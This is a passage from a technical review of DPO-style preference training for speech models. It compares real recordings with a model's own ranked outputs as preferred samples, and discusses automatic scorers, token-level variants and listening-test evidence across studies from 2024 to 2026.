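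The comparison with PPO is less clear. PPO used a reward model trained on the same kind of pairs, but had only one round. After one round, DPO had the lower WER, while listeners rated PPO higher for both quality and voice similarity. On VCTK, whose speakers were absent from the training data, three rounds of DPO lowered WER from 8.8% to 7.9%, compared with 8.5% for PPO. Listeners still rated PPO slightly higher, at 3.53 against 3.47 for quality and 3.80 against 3.60 for voice similarity.

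Zhang and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on such pairs. They had the starting model generate several clips per text and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. WER rose from 7.2% to 8.0% on LibriSpeech but fell from 8.8% to 7.5% on VCTK. Being able to tell recordings from generated speech was evidently not enough for the reward model to reliably pick the more accurate of two generated clips.

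A fourth round of DPO made the speech worse. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the two samples in a pair must be neither too different nor too similar. In their view, the first round's dispreferred samples were so poor that the model learned little from them, and the fourth round's were too close to the recordings. Listeners' quality ratings fit this explanation, since they did not change in the first round and rose by 0.47 in the second. But WER does not fit it, because it fell as much in the first round as in the second, and by less in the third.

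One round lowered the WER of a much smaller language model, with 130 million parameters, from 11.4% to 9.3%. In a separate test, increasing the number of pairs from 50,000 to 250,000 did not increase the gains.

### Recordings against ranked outputs

SpeechAlign's experiments did not include DPO on pairs in which both samples came from the model. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS*, made that comparison in September 2024. Their language model had 1.15 billion parameters and had learned from 55,000 hours of speech. They did the preference training on LibriSpeech and compared two ways of making pairs:

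- The recording was the preferred sample, and a randomly chosen output of the model was the dispreferred one.
- The model generated several clips per text, and a network ranked them by speaker similarity. The preferred sample came from the top fifth and the dispreferred one from the bottom fifth.

They tested the models every 50 updates. The models trained on ranked outputs did better than both those trained with recordings and the starting model on WER, speaker similarity and predicted quality. Speaker similarity determined the ranking, so that measure favours the models trained on ranked outputs. The result is more convincing because the other two measures played no part in the choice of pairs.

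With real recordings as the preferred samples, the implicit reward ranked 99.9% of pairs correctly after only 20 updates. Tian and colleagues concluded that real and generated speech are trivially easy to tell apart as tokens, so training put little pressure on the model to improve its speech. This accuracy alone does not prove that learning had stopped, because it measures only which sample has the higher implicit reward, not by how much. A correctly ranked pair with a small margin still has a weight of almost 0.5 in the gradient.

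Tian and colleagues tried β values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 with both kinds of pair. Pairs with real recordings as the preferred sample did worse at every value, so a poor choice of β doesn't explain the result. For pairs of ranked outputs, the best value was 0.01, a tenth of what is usual for text.

DPO also made the generated speech longer. Dividing the log-probabilities by length reduced this effect and made the choice of β matter less. But all the length-normalised versions did worse overall than ordinary DPO with β = 0.01, so Tian and colleagues went back to the ordinary loss.

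They then varied the measure used to rank the outputs. Ranking by WER, speaker similarity or predicted quality improved all three, and each measure improved most when it determined the ranking. For a combined ranking, they ranked every clip from 0 to 9 on each measure and used the clips with the lowest totals as the preferred samples. This gave a balanced improvement. SFT on the preferred samples helped only marginally, whether or not DPO followed it. As in SpeechAlign, most of the benefit came from the contrast between preferred and rejected samples.

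Preference training lowered WER from 4.5% to 3.0%. In some tests, the trained model scored higher than human recordings on speaker similarity and predicted quality, so by these measures a recording is not always the best example available. Both scores are neural network estimates, however, and listeners might not prefer the generated speech. The model also improved on speech datasets not used in preference training.

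### The same comparison in Koel-TTS

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia made a second direct comparison in *Koel-TTS*. They trained a speech model with 380 million parameters on 18,000 hours of English. For preference training, they had the model generate six clips for each combination of text and voice, then ranked the clips using automatic measures of accuracy and speaker similarity. They used the best clip as the preferred sample and the worst as the dispreferred one.

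For comparison, they used a real recording instead of the best clip as the preferred sample, and kept the worst of six clips as the dispreferred sample. The loss fell almost to zero within a few hundred updates. With the usual settings, including β = 0.01, the model broke down and its character error rate exceeded 90%. Raising β to 1, halving the learning rate and stopping early prevented this. The table shows the results after these changes, for voices in the training data. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

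| Training | WER | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings, for comparison | 1.42% | 0.763 |
| Starting model | 3.02% ± 0.76 | 0.712 ± 0.002 |
| DPO, recording preferred | 2.88% ± 0.41 | 0.710 ± 0.005 |
| DPO, best own output preferred | 1.48% ± 0.34 | 0.737 ± 0.004 |

Using recordings as preferred samples made no measurable difference, while using ranked outputs halved the error rate and brought it close to that of real speech. Hussain and colleagues concluded that both the preferred and the rejected samples should come from the model's own outputs. In their preprint, they had also noted that researchers use real examples as preferred samples mainly when good ones are otherwise hard to get, citing SPIN and SpeechAlign.

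The two methods also used different texts. The ranked outputs came from 58,000 combinations of text and voice, 8,000 of which used difficult texts with repeated words or sounds. A language model had written these difficult texts, so no recordings of them existed. The pairs with recordings came from an ordinary audiobook collection. The difficult texts may therefore account for some of the advantage of ranked outputs. Still, being able to use any text is a practical reason to prefer a model's own outputs.

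### Why recordings make easy but uninformative pairs

Speech has many tokens per second, so a small but consistent difference between recordings and generated clips adds up. Koel-TTS uses 21.5 time steps per second with eight tokens each, or 1,720 tokens for a ten-second clip. A loss of 0.01 requires a margin of 4.6. With β = 0.01, the two log ratios must then differ by 460, or only 0.27 per token. If the recording's probability stayed the same, making each token of the generated clip 23% less probable would be enough.

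Traits unrelated to good speech could provide such a difference. Recordings contain room noise, breaths and microphone effects, which the codec may represent in characteristic patterns of tokens. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Hussain and colleagues identified the traits their models relied on, so this part of the explanation remains a hypothesis. Two clips from the same model share most of these traits, so to rank them correctly the policy has to learn what does differ, such as a wrong word or a voice that drifts away from the target.

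A trait that is easy to learn can also keep the policy from learning a more useful one. Suppose a recording and a generated clip differ in background noise and in one mispronounced word. Once the policy has separated them by a wide margin because of the noise, the pair has little weight in the gradient, so the mispronounced word has almost no further effect on training.

Tian and colleagues' recording pairs probably contained fewer useful differences, because the dispreferred sample was a random output. If the model makes a mistake in 20% of its clips, only 20% of these pairs include a mistake. If it generates ten clips per text and the mistakes are independent, 89% of texts yield both a correct clip and a faulty one, which can be paired by ranking the clips for accuracy. Random selection can't explain the result for Koel-TTS, where the dispreferred sample was the worst of six clips in both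 cases.

Rafailov and colleagues recommended that both samples come from the reference policy or a similar model, but a recording comes from neither. As with the Hamiltonian cycles, the recording's exact tokens may be so improbable that even a large relative increase in their probability has no visible effect on what the model generates. The probability that training takes from the model's own clips might go to better speech or to noise.

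This could explain why the character error rate was above 90% even though the loss was close to zero. The formula for the best policy also supports this explanation, since β = 0.01 raises the ratio between the two distributions to the hundredth power. Hussain and colleagues did not report whether the recordings themselves became less probable, but Vu and colleagues later measured such a fall in another system.

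### Possible reasons for SpeechAlign's success

Zhang and colleagues showed that recordings can improve a model, and Tian and colleagues showed that ranked outputs improve one more, so the results conflict less than they appear to. In relative terms, recordings lowered WER by 7% after one round of SpeechAlign and by 17% after three. In Koel-TTS they lowered it by 5%, which was well within the margin of error. Ranked outputs lowered it by 33% for Tian and colleagues and by 51% in Koel-TTS. The systems, test sentences and speech recognisers all differed, so these percentages are only roughly comparable.

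Several differences between the studies might explain why SpeechAlign's gains were clearer than those of Koel-TTS when it used recordings as preferred samples. No experiment here tested these differences separately, so the explanations below are conjecture.

SpeechAlign may have started from a weaker model, which could improve more by imitating real speech. Its results support this, since one round lowered WER by 18% for its smaller language model and 7% for the larger one. In the self-play experiments on images, the model was also weaker than the source of its preferred samples. But the starting error rates of 7.2%, 4.5% and 3.0% come from different tests, so they don't show how much weaker SpeechAlign's model was.

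Using new dispreferred samples in each round may also have helped. As the model improved, its outputs came closer to the recordings, so the remaining differences may have been more useful to learn. This would fit the rise in rated quality after the first round, but it can't explain the first round's lower error rate, which the model achieved with a single fixed set of outputs.

The value of β could also matter. SpeechAlign's loss corresponds to β = 1, at which the theoretical target is the distribution of recordings, and Koel-TTS needed the same value to avoid breaking down. But when Tian and colleagues used β = 1, recordings were still not competitive as preferred samples.

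SpeechAlign also trained only on the first layer of tokens, whereas the Koel-TTS pairs included all eight tokens per time step. The first layer may contain less information about the room and the microphone, and so fewer irrelevant traits. But even first-layer tokens from recordings and from the model formed separate clusters before training.

Recordings may be more useful in SFT than as preferred samples. *Beyond Labeled Datasets* (Zhuravlov and Sydorskyi, 2025) compared SFT on recordings with DPO on ranked outputs, starting both from the public speech model xTTSv2. For DPO, the model generated ten clips per text, and three automatic measures ranked them. The training data and test sentences both came from the single-speaker LJ Speech collection and the multi-speaker VCTK collection.

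| Training | WER, LJ Speech | Speaker similarity, LJ Speech | WER, VCTK | Speaker similarity, VCTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.1% | 0.423 | 2.0% | 0.481 |
| SFT on recordings | 5.6% | 0.481 | 4.1% | 0.500 |
| DPO on ranked outputs | 4.3% | 0.445 | 1.4% | 0.471 |

DPO gave the lower error rate on both collections, and SFT gave the higher speaker similarity. The similarity difference is clear for LJ Speech but close to the margin of error for VCTK. When a model is learning to sound like one particular speaker, recordings contain information that its own clips may lack.

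## Ranking a model's own speech by automatic measures, 2025 to 2026

Most speech studies from 2025 and 2026 train on pairs in which both clips come from the model, as Tian et al. and Hussain et al. had recommended. Automatic measures decide which clip is better, so the results depend heavily on what those measures capture.

### The best clip against the worst

As in Koel-TTS, the model usually generates several clips of the same text, automatic measures score them, and DPO trains on the best clip against the worst. Studies generate between 5 and about 30 clips per text, and many drop pairs whose scores are close. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a typical mix of measures: WER, speaker similarity, loudness consistency, predicted quality and ratings from language models. *JoyVoice* (2025) describes a simpler rule that pairs clips that have no recognition errors with clips that have some.

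Voxtral TTS combines the DPO loss with the model's original training loss on high-quality speech. Training stopped after one pass through the data because longer training on synthetic speech made the voice more robotic.

### A reward model used before training

DPO removes the reinforcement learning loop, but developers still need a way to judge outputs. In this procedure, the scorer serves as the reward model, though it isn't called one. It ranks a fixed set of outputs once, before training starts, whereas the reward model in RLHF scores new outputs throughout training. Some scorers, such as UTMOS, learned from human ratings, much as a reward model learns from human comparisons.

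In *Align-SLM*, Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024) scored clips in advance because they considered that scoring them during training would take too much computation. Each clip required a vocoder to produce the sound, a speech recogniser to transcribe it and a language model to rate the transcript.

Early scoring also limits how far the policy can exploit the scorer, since the scorer never rates the policy's later outputs. But errors in the scores become errors in the labels, and choosing clips with extreme scores makes this worse. Suppose a clip's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 clips will score about 2.5 points above the mean, but only half of that gap will reflect better quality.

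The ground truth still helps to rank the model's clips, though it is not one of the samples in a pair. Counting errors with a recogniser requires the intended text, and measuring speaker similarity requires a real recording of the voice. When a model cleans up a damaged recording, developers can compare its output with the undamaged original.

### INTP and difficult sentences

Speech models that read ordinary sentences well often skip, repeat or mispronounce words in tongue twisters and in sentences that mix languages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Intelligibility across Diverse Domains via Preference Alignment*, built the INTP dataset to reduce these errors. It has about 250,000 pairs in English and Chinese, with more than 2,000 hours of speech.

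The clips came from three models of different types: ARS, which generates tokens one at a time; F5-TTS, which uses flow matching; and MaskGCT, which fills in hidden tokens. The texts included ordinary sentences, sentences with repeated words and sentences that mix the two languages. The researchers made pairs in three ways:

- One model read a text five times with different settings. The clip with the lowest WER became the preferred sample and the one with the highest WER the dispreferred sample. The researchers dropped pairs with a gap of less than 6 percentage points.
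- They compared clips of the same text from different models, again by WER. Even ARS, the weakest model in their comparison, sometimes beat the strongest, so this could supply better preferred samples.
- A language model altered the text so that a speech model would read it wrongly. For example, "A panda eats shoots and leaves" became "A pan duh eights shots n leafs". The resulting clip was the dispreferred sample for the original sentence, much like the clips from altered captions in Tango 2.

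ARS could use the ordinary DPO loss. For F5-TTS, the researchers used squared velocity errors in place of log-probabilities, as in other flow-matching versions of DPO. For MaskGCT, they hid some tokens in both clips and used the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference policy gave to the correct tokens. β was 0.1 for ARS, 10 for MaskGCT and 1,000 for F5-TTS. These values are not comparable because β multiplies a different quantity in each loss.

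They also trained CosyVoice 2 and their own model, Ints, neither of which had produced any of the clips. The table shows averages over four kinds of test: ordinary sentences, tongue twisters and repetitions, mixed languages, and texts in a different language from the voice sample. The last column shows listeners' judgements of whether a clip was free of reading errors.

| Model | WER before and after | Speaker similarity before and after | Clips without reading errors before and after |
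|---|---|---|---|
| ARS | 24.5%, 15.4% | 0.683, 0.692 | 71.0%, 89.0% |
| F5-TTS | 17.8%, 9.6% | 0.615, 0.591 | 69.2%, 84.8% |
| MaskGCT | 14.0%, 9.7% | 0.694, 0.699 | 87.1%, 93.5% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 13.1%, 10.6% | 0.669, 0.670 | 82.5%, 93.0% |
| Ints | 12.0%, 8.0% | 0.643, 0.641 | 88.8%, 93.7% |

Most of the improvement was on difficult texts. The WER of F5-TTS fell from 3.4% to 2.4% on ordinary sentences and from 34.0% to 16.0% on mixed-language ones. Ints also made fewer errors in Japanese, Korean, German and French, although INTP contains none of these languages. A second round, with new pairs from the trained Ints model, lowered its average WER from 8.0% to 7.1%.

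The dispreferred samples mattered here too. SFT on only the preferred clips of ordinary sentences lowered the average WER of ARS from 24.5% to 22.3%, while DPO on the same clips and their dispreferred partners lowered it to 16.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also asked people to check the labels on ordinary sentences. For F5-TTS, listeners found no reading errors in 88% of the preferred clips and 16% of the dispreferred ones. For CosyVoice 2, the stronger model, the figures were 100% and 75%. Because listeners noticed no errors in most of its dispreferred clips, the ranking may often have reflected the recogniser's mistakes. Word error rate may become less useful for choosing pairs as models improve.

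WER agreed fairly well with judgements of naturalness. In 1,000 pairs of ordinary sentences, listeners found the preferred clip more natural 72% of the time and the dispreferred one 13% of the time, and heard no difference in the rest.

### Accurate speech with flat intonation

A speech model can have a low error rate and still lose prosody (the pitch, rhythm and phrasing of speech). In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found this in a Korean call-centre model they trained with GRPO. The reward combined the recogniser's character error rate with the average log-probability of the generated tokens.

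The error rate fell from 2.9% to 2.2%, but the speech became nearly monotone. Listeners compared clips in pairs, and the researchers converted their votes into Elo ratings. The model's rating fell from 1150 to 754, the lowest of the nine systems. With a gap of that size, listeners would choose the original model about 91% of the time.

Recognition errors may not be the only cause, because a reward for high token probabilities also favours predictable speech, which could flatten intonation directly. When the researchers added speaker similarity to the reward, the model often failed to stop after finishing the text, and its error rate rose to 42.6%.

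Their alternative was DPO with human labels. In each of three rounds, the current model generated new clips, people labelled 200 pairs, and the model from the previous round was the reference policy. The first round started from the original model, so the experiment did not test whether DPO could repair the monotone model.

| Model | Character error rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.9% | 1150 |
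| GRPO | 2.2% | 754 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.8% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.6% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.3% | 1064 |

Only the second round had a higher rating than the original model. Its 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, which could be chance with 596 votes spread over nine systems. The drop after GRPO is much too large to be chance. The study therefore gives good evidence against the narrow reward, but only weak evidence that a few hundred human labels improve prosody. The monotone speech also arose under online reinforcement learning, so it does not show how strongly the same scores would affect DPO.

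### Requiring several measures to agree

A developer can guard against the weaknesses of one measure by combining several. Tian and colleagues had added up ranks on three measures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, used a stricter rule for models that remove noise, echo and other damage from recordings. A clip became the preferred sample only if it beat the other clip on all of these measures:

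- NISQA, for predicted listening quality
- DNSMOS, for distortion and background noise
- SpeechBERTScore, for whether the content matches the ground truth
- speaker similarity, for whether the voice has changed

If four measures were unrelated, the same clip would score higher on all four in only one pair out of eight. The rule therefore discards many candidate pairs, but more are easy to generate. The resulting dataset, GenSR-Pref, has about 80,000 pairs from three restoration models: one autoregressive, one that fills in masked tokens and one that uses flow matching.

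To test the rule, the researchers trained the autoregressive model on pairs chosen by all four measures or by only one. The table shows the model's results on damaged speech.

| Measures used to choose pairs | DNSMOS | NISQA | SpeechBERTScore | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 3.294 | 4.556 | 0.788 | 0.894 |
| All four | 3.331 | 4.850 | 0.803 | 0.904 |
| NISQA | 3.300 | 4.810 | 0.785 | 0.896 |
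| DNSMOS | 3.317 | 4.600 | 0.792 | 0.896 |
| Speaker similarity | 3.285 | 4.577 | 0.792 | 0.901 |
| SpeechBERTScore | 3.291 | 4.612 | 0.804 | 0.901 |

The unanimous rule gave the best result on three measures and came within 0.001 of the best on the fourth. It even raised NISQA more than choosing pairs by NISQA did, possibly because requiring agreement removes pairs that one measure ranks wrongly. Choosing pairs by a single measure did little harm. The largest declines were 0.009 for DNSMOS and 0.003 for SpeechBERTScore, so this experiment gives only mild evidence that relying on a single measure makes the model's speech worse.

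Zhang and colleagues also tried using the undamaged recording as the preferred sample in every pair with the masked model. The implicit reward soon ranked nearly all pairs correctly and its margin became very large, but the quality of the output collapsed. According to the researchers, the model can increase the margin simply by making everything except the recording less probable. The recording made a poor preferred sample even though it is the exact signal that a restoration model should recover, whereas in text-to-speech a recording is only one of many good ways to read a sentence.

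Each restoration model improved most with pairs from its own outputs. On audiobook recordings, for example, the masked model's NISQA score rose from 4.35 to 4.65 with its own pairs but fell to 4.32 with pairs from the autoregressive model. This fits the original advice to sample pairs from the reference policy.

In INTP, by contrast, ARS improved slightly more with other models' pairs than with its own. Its average WER fell to 16.9% with its own pairs, 16.6% with pairs from F5-TTS and 16.4% with pairs from MaskGCT. Perhaps all speech models misread words in similar ways, while each restoration model leaves its own kind of distortion, but neither study tested this.

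### The same candidates ranked three ways

The clearest test of the scorer's influence comes from target-speaker extraction, in which a model isolates one person's voice from a recording of several people. In *Breaking the Quality-Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model generate 16 candidates for each mixture of two voices. They ranked the same candidates by DNSMOS, by WER, and by similarity to a clean reference recording, then trained a separate model on the preference pairs from each ranking.

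The similarity measure used WavLM, a network trained on large amounts of natural speech. Its internal representations contain information about both the sounds and the speaker. DPO changed only the parts of the model that encode the mixture and generate the tokens for its content. The parts that turn these tokens into sound stayed frozen.

For each ranking, the researchers tried five values of β and saved the model at three points in training. The table shows the setting they highlighted for each ranking, with error rates from the full list of results. A separate network, WeSpeaker, measured speaker similarity.

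| Ranking | DNSMOS | WER | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 3.121 | 12.9% | 0.848 |
| DNSMOS | 3.257 | 16.1% | 0.823 |
| WER | 3.110 | 13.1% | 0.855 |
| WavLM similarity | 3.122 | 12.3% | 0.853 |

Ranking by DNSMOS produced cleaner-sounding speech with more wrong words. In one example, the trained model removed low frequencies and the short bursts of sound that distinguish consonants, apparently because DNSMOS treats them as noise. With β = 0.9, longer training raised WER to 31.6%, while DNSMOS remained above its starting value.

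Peng and colleagues attribute the even worse results at lower β to the same exploitation of DNSMOS. But at β = 0.3, DNSMOS fell to 1.42 while WER reached 81%. Successful exploitation would have kept DNSMOS high, so this looks more like a general breakdown of the policy.

Ranking by WER did not reduce WER, although it had for INTP, possibly because INTP included only pairs with a clear gap in WER, whereas this study always took the top and bottom candidates. When several candidates have the same number of errors, WER can't separate them.

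The evidence for WavLM is weaker than the evidence against DNSMOS. Only one of WavLM's 15 settings had a clearly lower WER than the model without DPO. The reported 10.9% relative reduction in WER also includes the effect of a change to the network's architecture, which lowered WER from 13.8% to 12.9% before DPO began.

### Feedback on part of a sentence

A clip may be fine except for one mispronounced word, but the ordinary DPO loss treats the whole clip as good or bad. If 20 of its 500 tokens are faulty, the other 480 also affect the margin, so training can lower the loss without correcting the word.

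Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) described a method called FPO in *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech*. They scored clips by a weighted combination of intelligibility, predicted quality, speaker similarity and the difference in length from the real recording. They paired the best and worst clips if the two scores differed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

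They then marked the faulty tokens. For a mispronunciation or an unnatural pause, they marked only the affected part. For a repeated or missing word, they marked everything from that point on, because later speech often goes wrong too. The model still processes both clips in full, but only the marked tokens contribute to the loss. Software located most faults, and professional annotators judged the pauses.

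The table compares FPO with ordinary DPO for CosyVoice, an earlier model than CosyVoice 2. A clip counts as bad if its UTMOS score is below 3 or its error rate is above 20%.

| Training | Character error rate, Chinese | WER, English | Bad clips, Chinese | Bad clips, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 7.0% | 31% | 24% |
| DPO, 1,000 examples | 7.8% | 6.5% | 17% | 13% |
| DPO, 5,000 examples | 4.1% | 3.9% | 9% | 8% |
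| FPO, 1,000 examples | 3.9% | 3.2% | 8% | 5% |
| FPO, 5,000 examples | 3.1% | 2.6% | 3% | 2% |

FPO did slightly better than ordinary DPO with a fifth of the examples. But each example takes more work to prepare, so human effort falls by less than four-fifths. Predicted quality and speaker similarity hardly changed.

Kotoge and Sasaki (2025), in *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech*, found a way to weight tokens without marking them. They tested it on the Japanese word 辛い, which is pronounced "karai" when it means spicy and "tsurai" when it means hard to bear. They generated five clips per voice for each of 5,000 sentences containing the word. For many sentences, the clips were all right or all wrong, so they could not be used to pair a right clip with a wrong one.

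Their method, TKTO, extends KTO, which learns from separate good and bad samples. It first trains two auxiliary models, π⁺ with the correct labels and π⁻ with the labels reversed. If the two give a token very different probabilities, that token probably matters to the label. Its weight in the loss is

w = exp(μ · log [π⁺(token) / π⁻(token)]),

where μ is 1 for good samples and −1 for bad ones, and the logarithm is limited to values between −2 and 2. For tokens of the ambiguous word, the logarithm averaged 0.22 in good samples and −1.54 in bad ones, which correspond to weights of about 1.2 and 4.7. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens that make a pronunciation wrong.

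The table shows results for the female voice. The paired data had about 1,500 pairs, and the unpaired data had about 9,000 separate samples.

| Training | Correct readings of the word | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 12.8% |
| DPO, paired | 70.6% | 12.0% |
| KTO, paired | 65.4% | 6.6% |
| KTO, unpaired | 93.3% | 7.9% |
| TKTO, paired | 68.1% | 5.9% |
| TKTO, unpaired | 94.9% | 7.5% |

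Kotoge and Sasaki report that TKTO improves accuracy by 39% and reduces the character error rate by 54%, but no single model achieved both. The accuracy figure comes from training on unpaired data, and the error rate figure from training on paired data. Most of the accuracy gain came from using the unpaired samples, since ordinary KTO reached 93.3% accuracy without token weights.

A third approach adds a signal from inside the model. In *AlignDPO*, Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026) used this signal to reduce hallucinations, in which a speech model skips, repeats or invents words. These errors often occur when the model loses its place in the text. Such a model has many attention heads, components that determine which parts of the input to use at each step. In their model, three heads followed the text from left to right as the speech progressed.

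The researchers measured how well these heads kept their place using connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each slice of speech, a head spreads its attention over the text. CTC adds up the probabilities of all the ways to move through the whole text in order, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, divided by the length of the text. AlignDPO adds this loss for the preferred sample only:

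L = L_DPO + λ · L_CTC(y_w), with λ = 0.1.

To make the 156,000 training pairs, the model generated 20 to 30 clips per text. The preferred clip had to match the text almost exactly and have the higher speaker similarity, and two speech recognisers had to agree on the judgements. The table shows results on 706 English sentences. A hallucination is severe if it affects at least four content words.

| Training | WER | Clips flagged for hallucination | Severe hallucinations |
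|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 29.8% | 4.4% |
| DPO | 7.0% | 15.0% | 1.4% |
| AlignDPO | 5.2% | 11.3% | 0.6% |

About half of the clips that the detector flags are false alarms, so people also checked 53 clips from each model. They found hallucinations in 24 clips from the original model, 10 from the DPO model and 5 from the AlignDPO model. The overall trend is clear, but the difference between DPO and AlignDPO could be due to chance in a sample this small. The larger automatic test found a statistically significant difference between the two.

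Constraining the attention heads more strongly did not always help. When Zhou and colleagues applied the CTC loss to all the data during supervised training, the heads became very sharply focused, but the detector still flagged 28.6% of clips. The heads could still focus on the wrong place in the text.

Restricting the term to preferred samples made no clear difference on ordinary sentences. On 500 long and difficult texts, it gave a WER of 27.0%, compared with 30.2% when the term covered both samples and 29.7% for plain DPO.

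### Ranking speech by its meaning

In text-to-speech, the text is fixed and only its delivery can vary. A spoken language model continues a spoken prompt in its own words, without written text, and often produces grammatical phrases that make little sense together. Lin and colleagues used DPO to make these continuations more coherent. There is no single correct continuation, so their method ranks them without a ground truth.

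TWIST, an existing spoken language model, generated several continuations of each prompt. Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribed them, and Mistral 7B, a text model, rated each transcript from 1 to 5 for meaning and likelihood. Continuations rated 3 or more could serve as preferred samples, while those that were rated 1 or repeated themselves too much were dispreferred.

The alternative was to rank by perplexity, which is low when a text model can predict the words well. The table compares the two rankings for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. In the story test, the model chooses between the real ending of a spoken story and an ending from another story.

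| Training | Perplexity | Correct story endings | Rating by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114.9 | 69.7% | 1.82 |
| DPO, ranked by perplexity | 52.1 | 67.7% | 1.85 |
| DPO, ranked by Mistral's ratings | 100.5 | 74.2% | 2.06 |

Ranking by perplexity cut the perplexity of the model's continuations by more than half but did not make them more meaningful. It did improve the model's ability to recognise grammatical sentences, so predictable wording seems to be a better guide to grammar than to meaning.

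With more data and a second round using higher thresholds, a version with 7 billion parameters chose the correct story ending 86.8% of the time, up from 75.4%. Human accuracy on this test is about 90%. Predicted audio quality stayed about the same or improved slightly.

### How far listeners confirmed the gains

Most of these studies included listening tests, and listeners usually preferred the trained model. The table shows comparisons with the same model before preference training.

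| Model and question | Trained model better | No preference | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice with FPO, naturalness | 54.3% | 24.1% | 21.6% |
| AlignDPO, naturalness | 54.7% | 17.1% | 28.2% |
| Autoregressive restoration, preference | 54.5% | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| Masked restoration, preference | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| Flow-matching restoration, preference | 36.4% | 42.4% | 21.2% |
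| ARS with INTP, similarity to the voice | 46.4% | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| F5-TTS with INTP, similarity to the voice | 9.5% | 66.7% | 23.8% |

The tests were small. The restoration percentages could come from as few as 33 judgements per model, and if so, the result for flow matching could be due to chance. FPO and AlignDPO each had 15 listeners. Only one person rated Kotoge and Sasaki's clips, so their increase in naturalness from 4.15 to 4.26 is weak evidence of improvement. Align-SLM had stronger support, with ten ratings for each sample from 100 prompts. Its average rating for meaningfulness rose from 3.48 to 3.73, compared with 3.50 for the real continuations.

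Listeners may also prefer one clip's naturalness only because they heard fewer wrong words in it. The AlignDPO test used only clips without hallucinations to avoid this problem. Listeners still preferred AlignDPO to plain DPO, by 46.0% to 33.6%, so its benefit went beyond removing errors.

For INTP, listeners rated the trained models as more natural by an average of 0.17 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They also noticed the lower speaker similarity of F5-TTS, the one clear loss in the automatic scores, although the study describes voice similarity as improved for all five models.

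Two rival preference methods scored higher than FPO on automatic measures of predicted quality and speaker similarity, but listeners preferred FPO to both. Yao and colleagues suggest that a sudden local fault bothers people more than a slightly worse overall sound. Peng and colleagues reported no listening test, so nobody has checked whether people would rank their three models in the same order.

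## Controlled tests of real and expert recordings in 2026

Earlier comparisons of recordings with ranked outputs often changed more than one variable. In the Koel-TTS comparison, for example, the pairs with recordings and the pairs of ranked outputs came from different texts. Two studies from the second half of 2026 kept more of the set-up fixed. In the first, only the pairs and the loss varied, and using recordings as the preferred samples made the model almost unusable. The second compared recordings with speech from a stronger synthesiser. With ordinary DPO, recordings again made the model worse, while the synthetic speech reduced errors in most tests.

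### Laughter, sighs and other non-verbal sounds

In *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce a laugh, cough or sigh wherever the text has a tag for one. They fine-tuned CosyVoice 2 for four passes over Emilia-NV, which contains 573 hours of Mandarin speech with tags for 18 kinds of sound. For preference training, they selected about 100 hours of the same recordings and had the model generate eight clips of each sentence.

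A speech recogniser that transcribes both words and non-verbal sounds scored the clips. The score is a combined error rate, in which each syllable and each tag counts as one symbol. If a sentence has ten syllables and one laugh, and the clip leaves out the laugh, the error rate is 1/11, or 9%. Developers can give tags a higher weight; with a weight of 10, the error rate for the same omission is 10/20, or 50%.

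The table shows the combined error rate on 900 test sentences after one pass through the data, with β = 0.75 throughout. The starting model had an error rate of 3.47%.

| Preferred sample | Dispreferred sample | DPO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Worst own output | 93.42% | 9.43% |
| Recording or best own output, whichever scores better | Worst own output | 65.18% | 7.64% |
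| Best own output | Own output without non-verbal sounds | 22.95% | 3.68% |
| Best own output | Worst own output | 2.59% | 3.03% |

Only the pairs of best and worst outputs improved the model. The collapse with recordings is striking because the starting model had already trained on them. Rafailov and colleagues recommended this kind of fine-tuning for datasets from an outside source, but it did not prevent the collapse here. A very small β can't explain the collapse either, since the value used, 0.75, is several times the usual value for text.

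The second row tests a hybrid rule that uses the recording only if the recogniser finds fewer errors in it than in the model's best clip, and otherwise uses the clip. The rule removes recordings with a misread word or a missing laugh, but the error rate still reached 65%. Faulty recordings therefore explain little of the damage. In every pair that still contained a recording, the policy could lower the loss by learning to distinguish recorded speech from generated speech.

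The third row shows that easy pairs can do harm even when both clips come from the model. Every dispreferred clip lacked the non-verbal sounds, so the same obvious difference separated every pair. Li and colleagues point out that the pairs corrected an omission the starting model rarely made. The training also raised the error rate on ordinary words from 2.7% to 22.2%.

Adding an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 prevented the worst failures. With recordings, however, the error rate was still more than twice the starting model's. Further SFT on the recordings alone gave an error rate of 3.62%, so the DPO part of the loss caused most of the remaining increase.

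With ranked outputs, a second pass through the same pairs raised the error rate from 2.59% to 31.32%. With the SFT term, it rose only from 3.03% to 3.25%, and to 3.29% after a third pass. Li and colleagues attribute the instability to the policy drifting away from the reference policy. Both clips in a pair became much less probable, and the dispreferred one fell further, which is the pattern of likelihood displacement.

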